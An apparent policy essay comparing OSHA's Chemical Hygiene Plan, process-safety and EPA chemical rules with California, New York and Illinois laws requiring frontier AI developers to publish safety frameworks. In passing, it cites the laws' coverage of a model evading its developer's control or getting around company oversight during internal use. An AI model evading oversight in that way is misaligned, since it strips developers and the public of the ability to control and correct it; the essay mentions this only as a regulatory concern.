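# The Chemical Hygiene Plan as a template for regulating frontier AI developers

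## What the Laboratory Standard requires and why it was written that way

A Chemical Hygiene Plan is a written safety programme for a laboratory that uses hazardous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, has required employers to write and follow one since the early 1990s under 29 CFR 1910.1450, usually called the Laboratory Standard. The standard lists the topics a plan must cover but leaves most of the content to the employer, who knows which chemicals the laboratory uses. The employer must also appoint a qualified employee, the Chemical Hygiene Officer, to give technical guidance on the plan.

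Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) face a problem much like the one OSHA had with laboratories. A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, each in its own way, and they know more about the hazards of their work than any agency does. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these companies to write their own safety plans. The Laboratory Standard has been in use for more than three decades, so it is a natural place to look for a template. However, it does not require anyone outside the employer to review the plan. Illinois included outside review in its law for AI developers in July 2026.

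### Why OSHA wrote a separate rule

OSHA's early health standards, which it began publishing in the early 1970s in subpart Z of its regulations, dealt mostly with one toxic substance at a time. Many contain a permissible exposure limit, the highest concentration of a substance to which an employer may legally expose a worker. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories* (2025), a statement justifying the Laboratory Standard's paperwork to the White House budget office, describes the workplace that these early standards assumed as an industrial operation where workers met a few toxic substances, used in large quantities in a continuous or repeated process. In a plant like that, it makes sense to study one substance closely, measure the air where people stand and build the ventilation to suit.

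Laboratory staff handle small amounts of many chemicals and carry out any one procedure only occasionally. Applying the industrial standards to laboratories could require a full control programme for a compound that a chemist uses twice a year.

The rule's flexibility depends on two more of the agency's reasons. Laboratories already used sealed containers, careful labelling, protective clothing and fume hoods (ventilated cabinets that draw vapours away from the worker), partly because these practices keep results reliable. Laboratory staff also had more training than most factory workers and usually understood the substances they handled. From this, OSHA concluded that laboratory exposures were generally below the concentrations that trigger extra duties under subpart Z, but its statement gives no measurements to support that conclusion. This matters to anyone who borrows the design, because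 OSHA loosened its detailed rules for workplaces it already believed were fairly safe.

A 1974 decision by a federal appeals court had freed laboratories from some of OSHA's detailed rules. In September 1983 a senator asked OSHA, on behalf of a scientist at the University of Idaho, about the air speeds it specified for fume hoods. Auchter (1983), then the head of OSHA, replied that only 13 standards on carcinogens specified such speeds, and that none of them applied to laboratories because of the court's decision. He added that many scientists had repeatedly told the agency that its industrial standards were "in most respects inappropriate for the laboratory setting". The rule then under consideration was meant to give laboratory workers the same level of protection as the general standards, with more freedom in how to provide it.

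The Laboratory Standard took nine years to finish. OSHA requested comments in *Toxic Chemicals/Labs* (1981) and produced a draft in *Toxic Substances in Laboratories* (1986). The draft already centred on the Chemical Hygiene Plan, which would replace the substance-by-substance standards. It also covered toxic substances that OSHA did not regulate, which a list of individual limits could not do. OSHA's *Occupational Exposures to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories*, the abstract of the final rule, gives 1 May 1990 as the date the standard took effect and 31 January 1991 as the deadline for employers to complete a plan and start carrying it out.

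Mark Hermodson, the head of biochemistry at Purdue University, complained to his congressman in February 1991 that the rules, taken literally, could take up a tenth or more of the faculty's time. His department had had three accidents he considered serious in ten years, and the worst injury was some scratches. He expected the paperwork to cost a lot and barely improve safety. The congressman forwarded the letter, and OSHA (1991) replied that a department with such a record probably had good practices already and would have little difficulty complying, since the rule "allows a large measure of flexibility in compliance methods".

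Neither man offered evidence about what plans do. Hermodson's accident count does not measure slow harm from repeated exposure, the rule's main target, and OSHA's reply listed benefits such as lower insurance premiums without quantifying them. His worry about cost looks weaker now, at least by OSHA's own estimate that writing a new plan takes eight hours. The agency received no comments when it asked for public views on the rule's paperwork in February 2025, which suggests that employers have come to tolerate the requirement. This does not settle Hermodson's other complaint, that a careful laboratory gains nothing from writing down its precautions.

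### What the rule requires

The Laboratory Standard (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) covers only laboratory use, which must meet four conditions. The work is on a "laboratory scale", meaning one person can easily and safely handle the containers. It involves several chemicals or procedures. It is not part of a production process and does not simulate one. Protective practices and equipment are available and in common use. A company that makes commercial quantities of a chemical stays under the ordinary industrial standards, even if it does some of the work in a room called a laboratory. The rule also excludes uses that cannot expose anyone to chemicals, such as running a ready-made pregnancy test.

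Where the Laboratory Standard applies, it replaces the other health standards in subpart Z, with some exceptions. The permissible exposure limits stay in force, as do any bans on eye and skin contact with particular substances. If exposure to a regulated substance routinely exceeds its "action level", a concentration set as an early trigger, the employer may also have to provide the air monitoring and medical surveillance that the substance's own standard prescribes.

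The employer must "develop and carry out" a written plan that meets two tests. The plan has to be "capable of protecting employees" from the health hazards of the chemicals in that laboratory, and it has to be capable of keeping exposures below the legal limits. An employer can therefore break the rule with a plan too weak to protect anyone, and equally with an excellent plan that stays in a drawer. The plan must contain eight elements, each with specific measures that the employer will take:

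1. standard operating procedures for work with hazardous chemicals;
2. the criteria by which the employer will choose control measures, such as ventilation, protective equipment and hygiene practices, with particular attention to extremely hazardous chemicals;
3. a requirement that fume hoods and other protective equipment work properly, and the steps that will ensure it;
4. provisions for informing and training employees;
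5. the circumstances in which an operation, procedure or activity needs the employer's approval before it starts;
6. provisions for medical consultations and examinations;
7. the people responsible for carrying out the plan, including a Chemical Hygiene Officer and, if appropriate, a Chemical Hygiene Committee;
8. additional protection for work with particularly hazardous substances, namely certain carcinogens, substances that harm reproduction and substances with high acute toxicity.

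Most of these items require the employer to address a topic but let it decide how. Under the fifth, for example, the rule doesn't list dangerous experiments that need permission; each employer must decide which of its own operations are risky enough and write that down where staff can read it. The eighth is more directive. The employer must consider a designated work area, containment devices, safe removal of waste and decontamination, and include each of them "where appropriate". Anyone copying the list should take it from the regulation, because OSHA's own fact sheet, *Laboratory Safety Chemical Hygiene Plan (CHP)*, gives a different eight. It omits the medical provisions and counts the annual review as an element.

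At least once a year, the employer must evaluate how effective the Chemical Hygiene Plan is and update it as necessary. Employees and their representatives must have ready access to the plan, and the employer must show it to OSHA on request. The employer does not send the plan to OSHA for approval, and the rule does not require an outside auditor, a certificate or a second opinion. The person who writes the plan, the officer who advises on it and the manager who reviews it can all work for the same employer, and in a small laboratory they may be one person. According to OSHA's *Laboratories*, a web page on enforcement, the agency has issued no compliance directive (its usual form of instructions to inspectors) for this standard.

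Other paragraphs of the Code of Federal Regulations add duties beyond the plan. An employer must measure exposure to a substance whose own standard requires monitoring if there is reason to believe that exposure routinely exceeds the action level, and must give employees the results within 15 working days. A worker who develops symptoms, or who was near a spill, must be able to see a doctor at no cost. If a laboratory makes a chemical of known composition for its own use, the employer must determine whether it is hazardous. If a reaction yields a by-product of unknown composition, the employer must assume that it is hazardous and apply the plan to it. This precautionary default is relevant to frontier AI because developers often learn what they have built only after building it.

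Much of the practical advice that people associate with Chemical Hygiene Plans is in an appendix, which under the regulation creates no obligations by itself. The appendix draws on *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory*, a handbook from the National Research Council, and covers such things as how to assess the risks of an experiment, which kinds of control to prefer and what a Chemical Hygiene Officer ordinarily does. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories* (2013) updated the appendix to match the handbook's 2011 edition without public notice and comment, on the ground that the change created no new rights or duties. The agency can therefore easily keep such guidance up to date with the science, but an inspector cannot cite an employer merely for ignoring it.

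The rule is also narrower than its reputation as a general laboratory safety law suggests. OSHA explained in the same document that the standard mainly addresses harm to health from exposure to chemicals. It defines hazardous chemicals as those that endanger health, such as poisons, carcinogens, corrosives and asphyxiants. The regulation defines physical hazards, such as explosives and flammable gases, separately, and they do not trigger the duty to write a plan. The 2013 appendix includes recommendations from an official study of an explosion at Texas Tech University, but these too are only advice. The binding text therefore mostly concerns exposures, which can be small and repeated and for which experts can often name a tolerable level. Less of it deals with sudden accidents, although the harms that worry AI legislators are mostly sudden.

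### How many laboratories it covers

According to OSHA's estimates for 2025, the standard covers 125,636 facilities and about 3.5 million workers. At that scale, the regulator is far removed from the details of each facility's work.

| Type of laboratory | Facilities | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial (testing, research and development) | 37,478 | 2,264,715 |
| Clinical (hospital and independent medical) | 27,645 | 573,195 |
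| Academic | 60,513 | 675,000 |
| Total | 125,636 | 3,512,910 |

These numbers are rough. The table is supposed to count only private employers, but its largest entry is 56,566 secondary schools, which OSHA calculated as 57 per cent of the 99,239 *public* schools. The 2.1 million workers in research and development come from a national survey of business research, not from a count of people who handle chemicals. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories* (1990), a fact sheet from the rule's first year, put the total at 34,214 laboratories and about 934,000 employees. Some of the difference may be real growth, but the numbers are too rough to establish a trend.

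Even so, the rough number of plans helps explain why OSHA left review to employers. An agency could not read and approve a hundred thousand plans a year, each covering a different set of chemicals. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator could read all their plans, and the practical case for leaving review to the employer is much weaker.

### Three ways to write a safety rule

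*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) provides terms for describing what OSHA did. It sorts rules by whether they intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its activity affects other people. A rule about fume hoods could intervene at any of these points.

A prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, specifies the means a firm must use. The old carcinogen standards were prescriptive where they specified the speed of the air entering a hood. An inspector can check such a rule with an instrument, and the firm knows exactly what to do. But the required speed may be wrong for an unusual experiment, and a firm that finds a better method gets no credit for it.

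A performance standard specifies the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Under a permissible exposure limit, for example, the employer may use a hood, a sealed box or a less toxic substitute, as long as the concentration reaching the worker stays below the limit. A performance standard only works if someone can define what result is good enough and then measure it.

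Management-based regulation requires firms to analyse their own risks and to write and follow a plan for controlling them, without prescribing equipment or results. Coglianese and Lazer argue that it can be effective when the regulated firms differ greatly and the results are hard to monitor. If firms were alike, the regulator could require one good method of all of them, and if results were easy to measure, it could set a target and check compliance. When neither is true, it can still require the people who know most about the hazard to analyse it systematically.

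They add that managers may find their own rules more reasonable than the government's and so comply more willingly, and that different firms can try different solutions. They also acknowledge the weak point, which is that nobody can define "good management" very exactly. A regulator that requires a plan must still decide what makes a plan acceptable.

Their case studies include other rules that take this approach. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to identify the processing stages where contamination could be controlled, set a limit for each stage, monitor it and correct any failure. The plants choose the limits themselves and need no advance approval, but they break the rule if they ship contaminated food. OSHA used a similar method for industrial chemicals in 1992, two years after the Laboratory Standard. That rule followed the 1984 chemical plant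 accident in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. It does deal with sudden releases and explosions, so a drafter who wants precedents for catastrophic accidents may find it a closer match than the Laboratory Standard.

The Laboratory Standard combines a performance standard with management-based regulation. The exposure limits set the required result, and according to OSHA's 1990 abstract, each employer determines through its plan how to achieve it. The standard also keeps a few prescriptive rules, such as the bans on skin contact.

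The exposure limits apply to only some of the hazardous chemicals that the plan must cover. For a substance with a legal limit, an inspector can measure the air and show that the plan has failed, however well written it is. For a hazardous chemical with no limit, only the plan protects the worker, and the inspector has to judge whether it was "capable of protecting employees". Laboratories also don't measure the air very often. In its cost estimate, OSHA assumes one air sample per facility per year because it considers overexposure rare. In practice, the standard therefore depends more on the quality of plans than its two-part structure suggests. The limits still matter because they let the agency test a plan, in at least some cases, against something the employer did not write.

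### What frontier developers do, and the laws that now cover them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models using more computing power than a legal threshold, which the US state laws set at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts text and other data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, use software and work through long tasks. Developers don't program the resulting abilities line by line, so they test a model during and after training to find out what it can do, including whether it could help someone carry out an attack, and whether its safeguards work.

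A company's staff may use a new model for weeks or months before the public can, often to write code or help build the next model. The company can release the model by offering access over the internet while keeping it on company computers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. It can also publish the model's weights for anyone to download, but it can't recall them afterward.

Harm can arise at each of these stages, and the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk reflects that. In the version of the bill published as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the term covers a significant and foreseeable risk that building, storing, using or releasing a model will contribute substantially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, the first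 of which is expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. California's law, from which Illinois borrowed heavily, also lists cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's evasion of its developer's control.

A Chemical Hygiene Plan protects the people who work in the laboratory, who can read it and have reason to complain if their employer ignores it. Most potential victims of an AI catastrophe have no connection with the developer, so the state laws require developers to publish much of what a laboratory need only show to its staff and, if asked, to OSHA.

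California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first of the three laws and has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed the third, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) traces much of the Illinois act's content to the two earlier acts.

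The counterpart of the Chemical Hygiene Plan in these laws is the frontier AI framework, a developer's written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. According to LegiScan's summary of the Illinois bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must publish the framework, follow it and update it every year. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual gross revenues above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

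Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as substantially harmonised and, in practice, a national standard, since developers will operate their models in all three states. The second view seems more accurate for the core duties, given how much Illinois copied, but less so for the annual independent audit, which only Illinois requires. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but at first only its disclosure and whistleblower duties will apply. The duties to have a framework and to commission an audit begin on 1 January 2028.

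## Deciding which developers and which hazards to cover

The Laboratory Standard applies to a kind of work, so it can cover one room of a company and not the next. OSHA requires the work to involve small containers and varied procedures, and the work cannot simulate a production process. A pilot plant that rehearses a manufacturing run is therefore not covered, even if research chemists run it. According to the full text on FindLaw, an employer whose laboratory makes a substance for someone outside the laboratory must also follow the Hazard Communication Standard, which requires labels and safety data sheets.

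A frontier developer's research looks like laboratory work until the company releases the model. After that, the company is producing something for outside users on a very large scale. If OSHA's test applied to AI, the developer would then exceed both limits, and a different rule would cover it from the time the public first uses the model.

### The rule for chemical plants

OSHA's Process Safety Management rule (29 CFR 1910.119), issued in 1992 after the Bhopal accident, applies when a single process holds at least a set quantity of a listed chemical. The thresholds in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* include 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia, 1,500 for chlorine and 100 for phosgene, a poison gas. Connected vessels count as one process, so a firm can't escape the rule by dividing its stock among linked tanks.

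An inspector can usually tell in one visit whether a site is covered. Oregon OSHA's *National Emphasis Program (NEP)* (1993) instructs state inspectors to ask for a list of the chemicals on site and their maximum quantities. If no chemical reaches a threshold and the site does not make explosives, the inspection ends.

A covered employer must first write down how the process works, including the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. A team then carries out a process hazard analysis to work out what could go wrong, which controls would prevent it and what would happen if those controls failed. At least one team member must have experience with that process. One accepted method is fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The team must update the analysis at least every five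 years.

Two further duties specify when work must stop for a check. Before hazardous chemicals enter a new or significantly modified facility, the employer must carry out a pre-startup safety review to confirm that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate and the operators have finished their training. For a new facility, the employer must also have dealt with the recommendations of the hazard analysis. The other duty, management of change, applies to any alteration except a like-for-like replacement. The employer must consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety and who has to authorise it. The Laboratory Standard is looser, since each employer decides which of its operations need approval.

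OSHA's Process Safety Management rule deals with disasters, but its purpose is to protect employees, according to *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that issued it. The rule defines a catastrophic release as one that presents "serious danger to employees in the workplace". People who live near the plant also benefit because the same release threatens them.

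The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a companion rule for those neighbours, the Risk Management Program, since 1996. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes how it works. A company must analyse its worst-case release, review its accident history, coordinate with local emergency services and send EPA a summary of its plan. The duties come in three tiers. The lightest is for processes that have caused no harm off site in the past five years and have no schools, hospitals or other public places within reach of the worst-case release. The heaviest is nearly identical to Process Safety Management.

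When a company adds up its quantities of chemicals, EPA also lets it leave out those it uses in a laboratory under qualified supervision, according to eCFR's *Threshold determination*. The company must still count chemicals it uses in pilot plants and specialty chemical production.

### Whether an AI company is more like a plant or a laboratory

The main argument for treating frontier AI like a chemical plant is that the people it could harm are mostly strangers to the developer. Plant operators work closest to the tank, so they have a personal reason to report a leaking valve, and a rule that protects them also gives the town some protection. But AI researchers are in no more danger than anyone else from the model they are testing. A drafter who copied OSHA's definitions, which refer to employees, would leave out nearly everyone the law ought to protect.

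EPA's rule is a better source for this part of the law, though its tiers don't transfer well. EPA can ask a company to draw a zone around a tank and check for schools inside it, but there is no equivalent zone for a model that people anywhere can use over the internet.

The scale of use also makes AI look more like a plant than a laboratory. A mistake at the bench usually affects the few people near it, while a flaw in a popular model affects everyone who relies on it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare widely used AI systems to large financial institutions for this reason. They argue that a single successful attack on such a model could make countless systems across the economy malfunction.

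However, an AI company does not run much the same process for years, as a chemical plant may. Process Safety Management assumes that the employer can describe the process, draw a diagram of it and state its safe limits before anyone analyses the hazards. Engineers can state safe limits for the pressure in a reactor, but nobody has equivalent limits for a new AI model. The five-year interval between hazard analyses would also span several generations of models. According to the rule's own appendix, checklists work well for a stable process but less well for one that has changed a lot.

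A description of how frontier models are developed can quickly go out of date. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon adopted the method, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount. Many people had expected the next advance to come from a much larger model, and a regulator who had written detailed rules around that expectation would have described the wrong process.

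This is a good reason not to copy the plant rule's documentation, but it does not affect the argument about victims. A law for AI can take its flexible plan from the laboratory rule and still protect the public, as EPA's rule does. Pre-startup review and management of change are also worth borrowing because they apply whenever something changes, which makes them more useful in a company that changes its methods often.

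Startup is harder to define. In a plant, the hazard arrives with the chemicals, so a review before then is early enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that any dangerous properties in a model will probably arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. The company's staff may then use the model long before the public does. A review just before public release could therefore come too late, so a drafter should require one before substantial internal use and consider another before a major training run.

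### Which developers the AI laws cover

Legislators needed a trigger that a company could check for itself, as a chemical firm can weigh its stock, and they chose computing power. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts the original training run towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, along with later changes such as fine-tuning (further training to adjust the model's behaviour) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good results).

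The $500 million revenue threshold for large developers includes affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent company can't avoid the heavier duties by training the model in a subsidiary with little revenue. California uses the same two thresholds, according to the National Law Review.

In Illinois, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model when releasing it, report critical safety incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Only large developers must also have a frontier AI framework, undergo an annual audit and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The civil penalty for failing to report an incident also applies only to large developers. The table applies these rules to invented cases.

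| Case | Duties under the Illinois act |
|---|---|
| A company with $2 billion in revenue releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | All of them |
| A start-up with $50 million in revenue releases an equally large model | Basic facts, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but no framework or audit |
| A company with $2 billion in revenue has never trained a model with more than 5 × 10^25 operations | None |
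| The first company also releases a smaller model, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations | The framework need not apply to the smaller model |
| The first company lets only its own staff use a new model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | The framework applies and the state receives risk summaries, but the company need not publish a report on the model |

The third and fourth cases are the most worrying, because a model can be very capable without passing the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that OpenAI's small models o1-mini and o3-mini passed 10^26 operations. Yet o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. Those models are old now, but developers can still get around the threshold, because the legal count includes only training and a model often performs better when it computes for longer while answering.

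Chemical firms can also avoid their thresholds, and the appendix to Process Safety Management suggests that small businesses could do so by ordering smaller shipments and keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site. This avoidance is welcome because keeping less of the chemical limits the size of an accident. A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations also avoids the law, but its model may be no safer than one just over the threshold.

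Counting training operations is also harder than weighing chlorine. Developers often train models on text written by other models, and a law could include or exclude the computing power used to generate that text. Training runs also fail and restart from a saved copy, which complicates the count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise both problems and warn that states may resolve them differently, so that one state covers a model and another does not. The Illinois definition specifies how to treat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention model-written text or restarted runs.

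A fixed threshold will also cover more companies as computing power becomes cheaper, including some that are no longer near the frontier. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators made three concessions to opponents. They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation, excluded models below the computing threshold, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Removing the Attorney General's power is probably the most damaging concession in the long run, because the legislature must now pass a new law each time the definition goes out of date.

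### Which hazards the laws cover

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the laws further. The California act, as printed in ETO AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and the Illinois act set the same minimum harm, measured in casualties or property damage. In Illinois, that harm must also come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

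The human oversight condition leaves a large gap. If a criminal uses a model to plan and carry out a cyberattack and supervises it throughout, the attack appears to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. Many small frauds that together cost billions would also fall outside it, because they are not a single incident.

The Illinois General Assembly excluded risks from information already public in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. It makes sense not to blame a developer for what anyone can read in a textbook. However, a model might collect scattered facts from hundreds of papers and turn them into workable instructions, and it is unclear under the act whether the original papers would count as substantially similar. A drafter could resolve this by asking how much the model adds to what a person could do without it.

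The Illinois act covers internal use, which is one of its better features. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public does not see these summaries, so outsiders must rely on the state to notice problems in unreleased models.

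### The case against covering anyone

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, doubts that the danger justifies new mandates. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fear that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic." A serious argument for his view is that OSHA wrote Process Safety Management after a series of fatal accidents, whereas the AI laws came before any comparable disaster. In addition, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research finding shows that models above the computing threshold of 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

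Even the chemical rules are open to this kind of doubt. In February 2026, EPA proposed to remove many of the requirements it had added to its Risk Management Program in 2024, partly because it lacked specific data showing that they reduced accidental releases. In an August summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year. If a regulator with decades of accidents to study can't show that such requirements work for chemicals, legislators should be modest about what similar requirements will do for AI.

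Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that, for now, the main purpose of regulation should be to find out how large the risks are. On this view, ignorance is a reason to require testing and disclosure, since companies hold most of the evidence and may otherwise keep it to themselves. This argument is persuasive for cheap duties that produce information, but it is a much weaker justification for expensive safeguards against a danger nobody has measured.

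Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The advantage of liability is that the state does not need to understand the technology in advance. But a court can act only after people have been hurt, and a small company that caused billions of dollars in damage could not pay for it. Regulation is also compatible with liability. The Illinois act leaves existing legal remedies in place and does not require anyone to obtain approval before releasing a model.

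Another objection is that established companies want regulation because it keeps competitors out. In late 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), citing a report in Axios, says that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of the rules that govern it.

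The thresholds partly rebut this charge. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US companies at the frontier at five to ten, and the state laws put the heaviest duties on the richest of them. A start-up with little revenue avoids most of the work, so the thresholds are a poor way for incumbents to exclude competitors.

But companies can also capture the content of a rule. A framework in Illinois must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest developers will have the most influence over what the industry agrees on. They could settle on practices that suit their own products or demand very little. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, accepts that regulation is necessary but objects to leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. That seems the right response to the charge of capture, which is a reason to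 have someone else write the standards rather than to go without them.

The last objection is that a plan costs small firms a larger share of their budgets, because writing one takes a certain amount of work whatever the size of the firm. EPA estimates that its proposed cuts would save 2,257 small private firms an average of $87,400 each over ten years, or less than $9,000 a year. About 70 per cent of the total savings for all facilities would come from no longer having to put safer technology in place, so most of the burden comes from changing the plant rather than producing documents. EPA made these estimates to support removing the requirements, so it had little reason to understate the savings.

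The AI laws use a revenue threshold to protect small firms. Under the Illinois act, this means two developers with equally dangerous models can have very different duties because one earns more. A firm with 100 pounds of phosgene, by contrast, must follow Process Safety Management however little it earns, because the gas is just as poisonous in a small company. EPA's lighter tiers depend mainly on the danger to neighbours and the type of process. For now, the high cost of training limits the number of low-revenue companies with dangerous models. As that cost falls, exempting them will become harder to defend.

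### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid many of these problems through entity-based regulation, which bases coverage on the company's characteristics. Their sample law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. US law already treats banks partly in this way, because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, regulators can approve each drug separately because a drug stays much the same once it leaves the factory.

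A spending threshold would cover a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing, which the $500 million revenue threshold misses. It would also let the plan cover everything the company does, which matters because some risks don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the safety tests, or a company might run hundreds of small models together. Each model could be under 10^26 operations even if the combined system was dangerous.

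Legislators could instead apply the law to any developer whose models have dangerous abilities, which would target the hazard directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward companies for not testing, because a developer that didn't look for dangerous abilities wouldn't learn that the law applied to it. Capability thresholds can still be useful inside a plan, once legislators have used some other criterion to decide which companies must have one.

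OSHA made a similar change when it replaced most of its substance-by-substance rules for laboratories with a single plan. The Illinois act makes this change only in part. It requires company-wide measures such as internal governance, but the framework need only apply to models above the computing threshold.

Companies might try to split their spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. A drafter could also combine the tests, covering any company that spends above a set amount or trains a model above a set size. Each covered company's plan would then have to address every model and system that could contribute to a catastrophe, including small ones.

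Neither test would cover a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that for developers behind the frontier "we do not have any very good answer". They expect that if such models became common, strict controls on possessing them would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They recommend spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would help no matter who built the model.

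## Writing a plan fitted to the developer's own hazards

After deciding which developers to cover, a drafter has to decide who will write the precautions for each one. The Laboratory Standard has the employer write them. Doing the same for AI would place a lot of trust in the companies, so convenience isn't enough to justify it.

### The case for letting the developer write it

Coglianese and Lazer favour management-based regulation where firms differ from one another and the results are hard to monitor. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI meets both conditions. The "guardrails" people often call for would require knowing in advance how AI will develop, and it is developing in too many directions for that. Coglianese and Crum would instead require companies to use "leashes", meaning flexible internal controls that keep people continuously in charge of AI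 systems.

Their example of a bad guardrail is a ban on giving a model any data about race. The model may still learn to discriminate by postal code, which often correlates with race, and the ban could stop the developer from finding out.

Much of the variety they describe comes from comparing very different products, such as film recommendations, cancer screening and self-driving cars. The handful of frontier developers differ less, because they build the same sort of general-purpose model by similar methods. If variety among firms were the only reason for each developer to write its own plan, a regulator could study those few companies closely and write one good set of rules for all of them.

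A better reason is that each of these models has many uses and can go wrong differently in each. The same model may write software, summarise medical records and plan holidays. Coglianese and Crum think a standard performance test is reasonable for an AI system that brakes a car, but they expect such tests to be much harder to apply to general-purpose models. Developers' methods also change quickly, so rules that fit every developer this year may be outdated next year.

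Catastrophic risk is also hard to measure because nobody can calculate an accident rate for a catastrophe that has not happened. So far, a careful developer has the same record as a careless but lucky one, so the regulator has to judge developers by what they do before any catastrophe. Developers hold most of the evidence for that judgement, including test results, records of internal use and early signs of trouble during training.

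However, a developer may not want to write down a hazard it knows about. If it finds an alarming ability in a model, it has commercial reasons to understate it. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may just "go through the motions" when they write their plans. They want regulators or other outsiders to audit the plans. For AI systems that have already caused problems, they suggest stricter duties, which could include getting the regulator to approve the plan.

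They also accept fixed rules where the right response to a particular risk is well known. A regulator could, for instance, require chatbots to refer users who ask for self-harm instructions to a crisis line. A few fixed rules would probably also suit how frontier developers store model weights, because other industries have long experience of protecting valuable data from theft.

### The two lists compared

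California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover, and the Illinois General Assembly copied them almost word for word. This table pairs each of the eight elements of a Chemical Hygiene Plan with the closest of those topics.

| Chemical Hygiene Plan | Nearest topic in a frontier AI framework | What the AI topic leaves out |
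|---|---|---|
| Standard operating procedures | Mitigations that follow from risk assessments | Step-by-step instructions for staff |
| Criteria for choosing control measures | Capability thresholds and the mitigations tied to them | Very little |
| Protective equipment that works, and steps to ensure it | Review of mitigations when deciding on release or extensive internal use; third-party assessment of whether they work | Routine checks at other times |
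| Information and training for employees | None | The whole element |
| Operations that need prior approval | The same review before release or extensive internal use | Every other operation |
| Medical consultations and examinations | Response to critical safety incidents | Care for anyone harmed |
| People responsible, including a Chemical Hygiene Officer | Internal governance practices | A designated officer |
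| Extra protection for particularly hazardous substances | Multiple tiers of capability threshold, which are optional | Specific measures that the developer must consider |

A Chemical Hygiene Plan must also be capable of protecting employees, while California requires a framework to describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" each topic. A developer that openly described a weak approach and then followed it would apparently comply. It would break the law if it ignored its framework, or if it made a materially false statement about the framework without a reasonable, good-faith belief that the statement was true.

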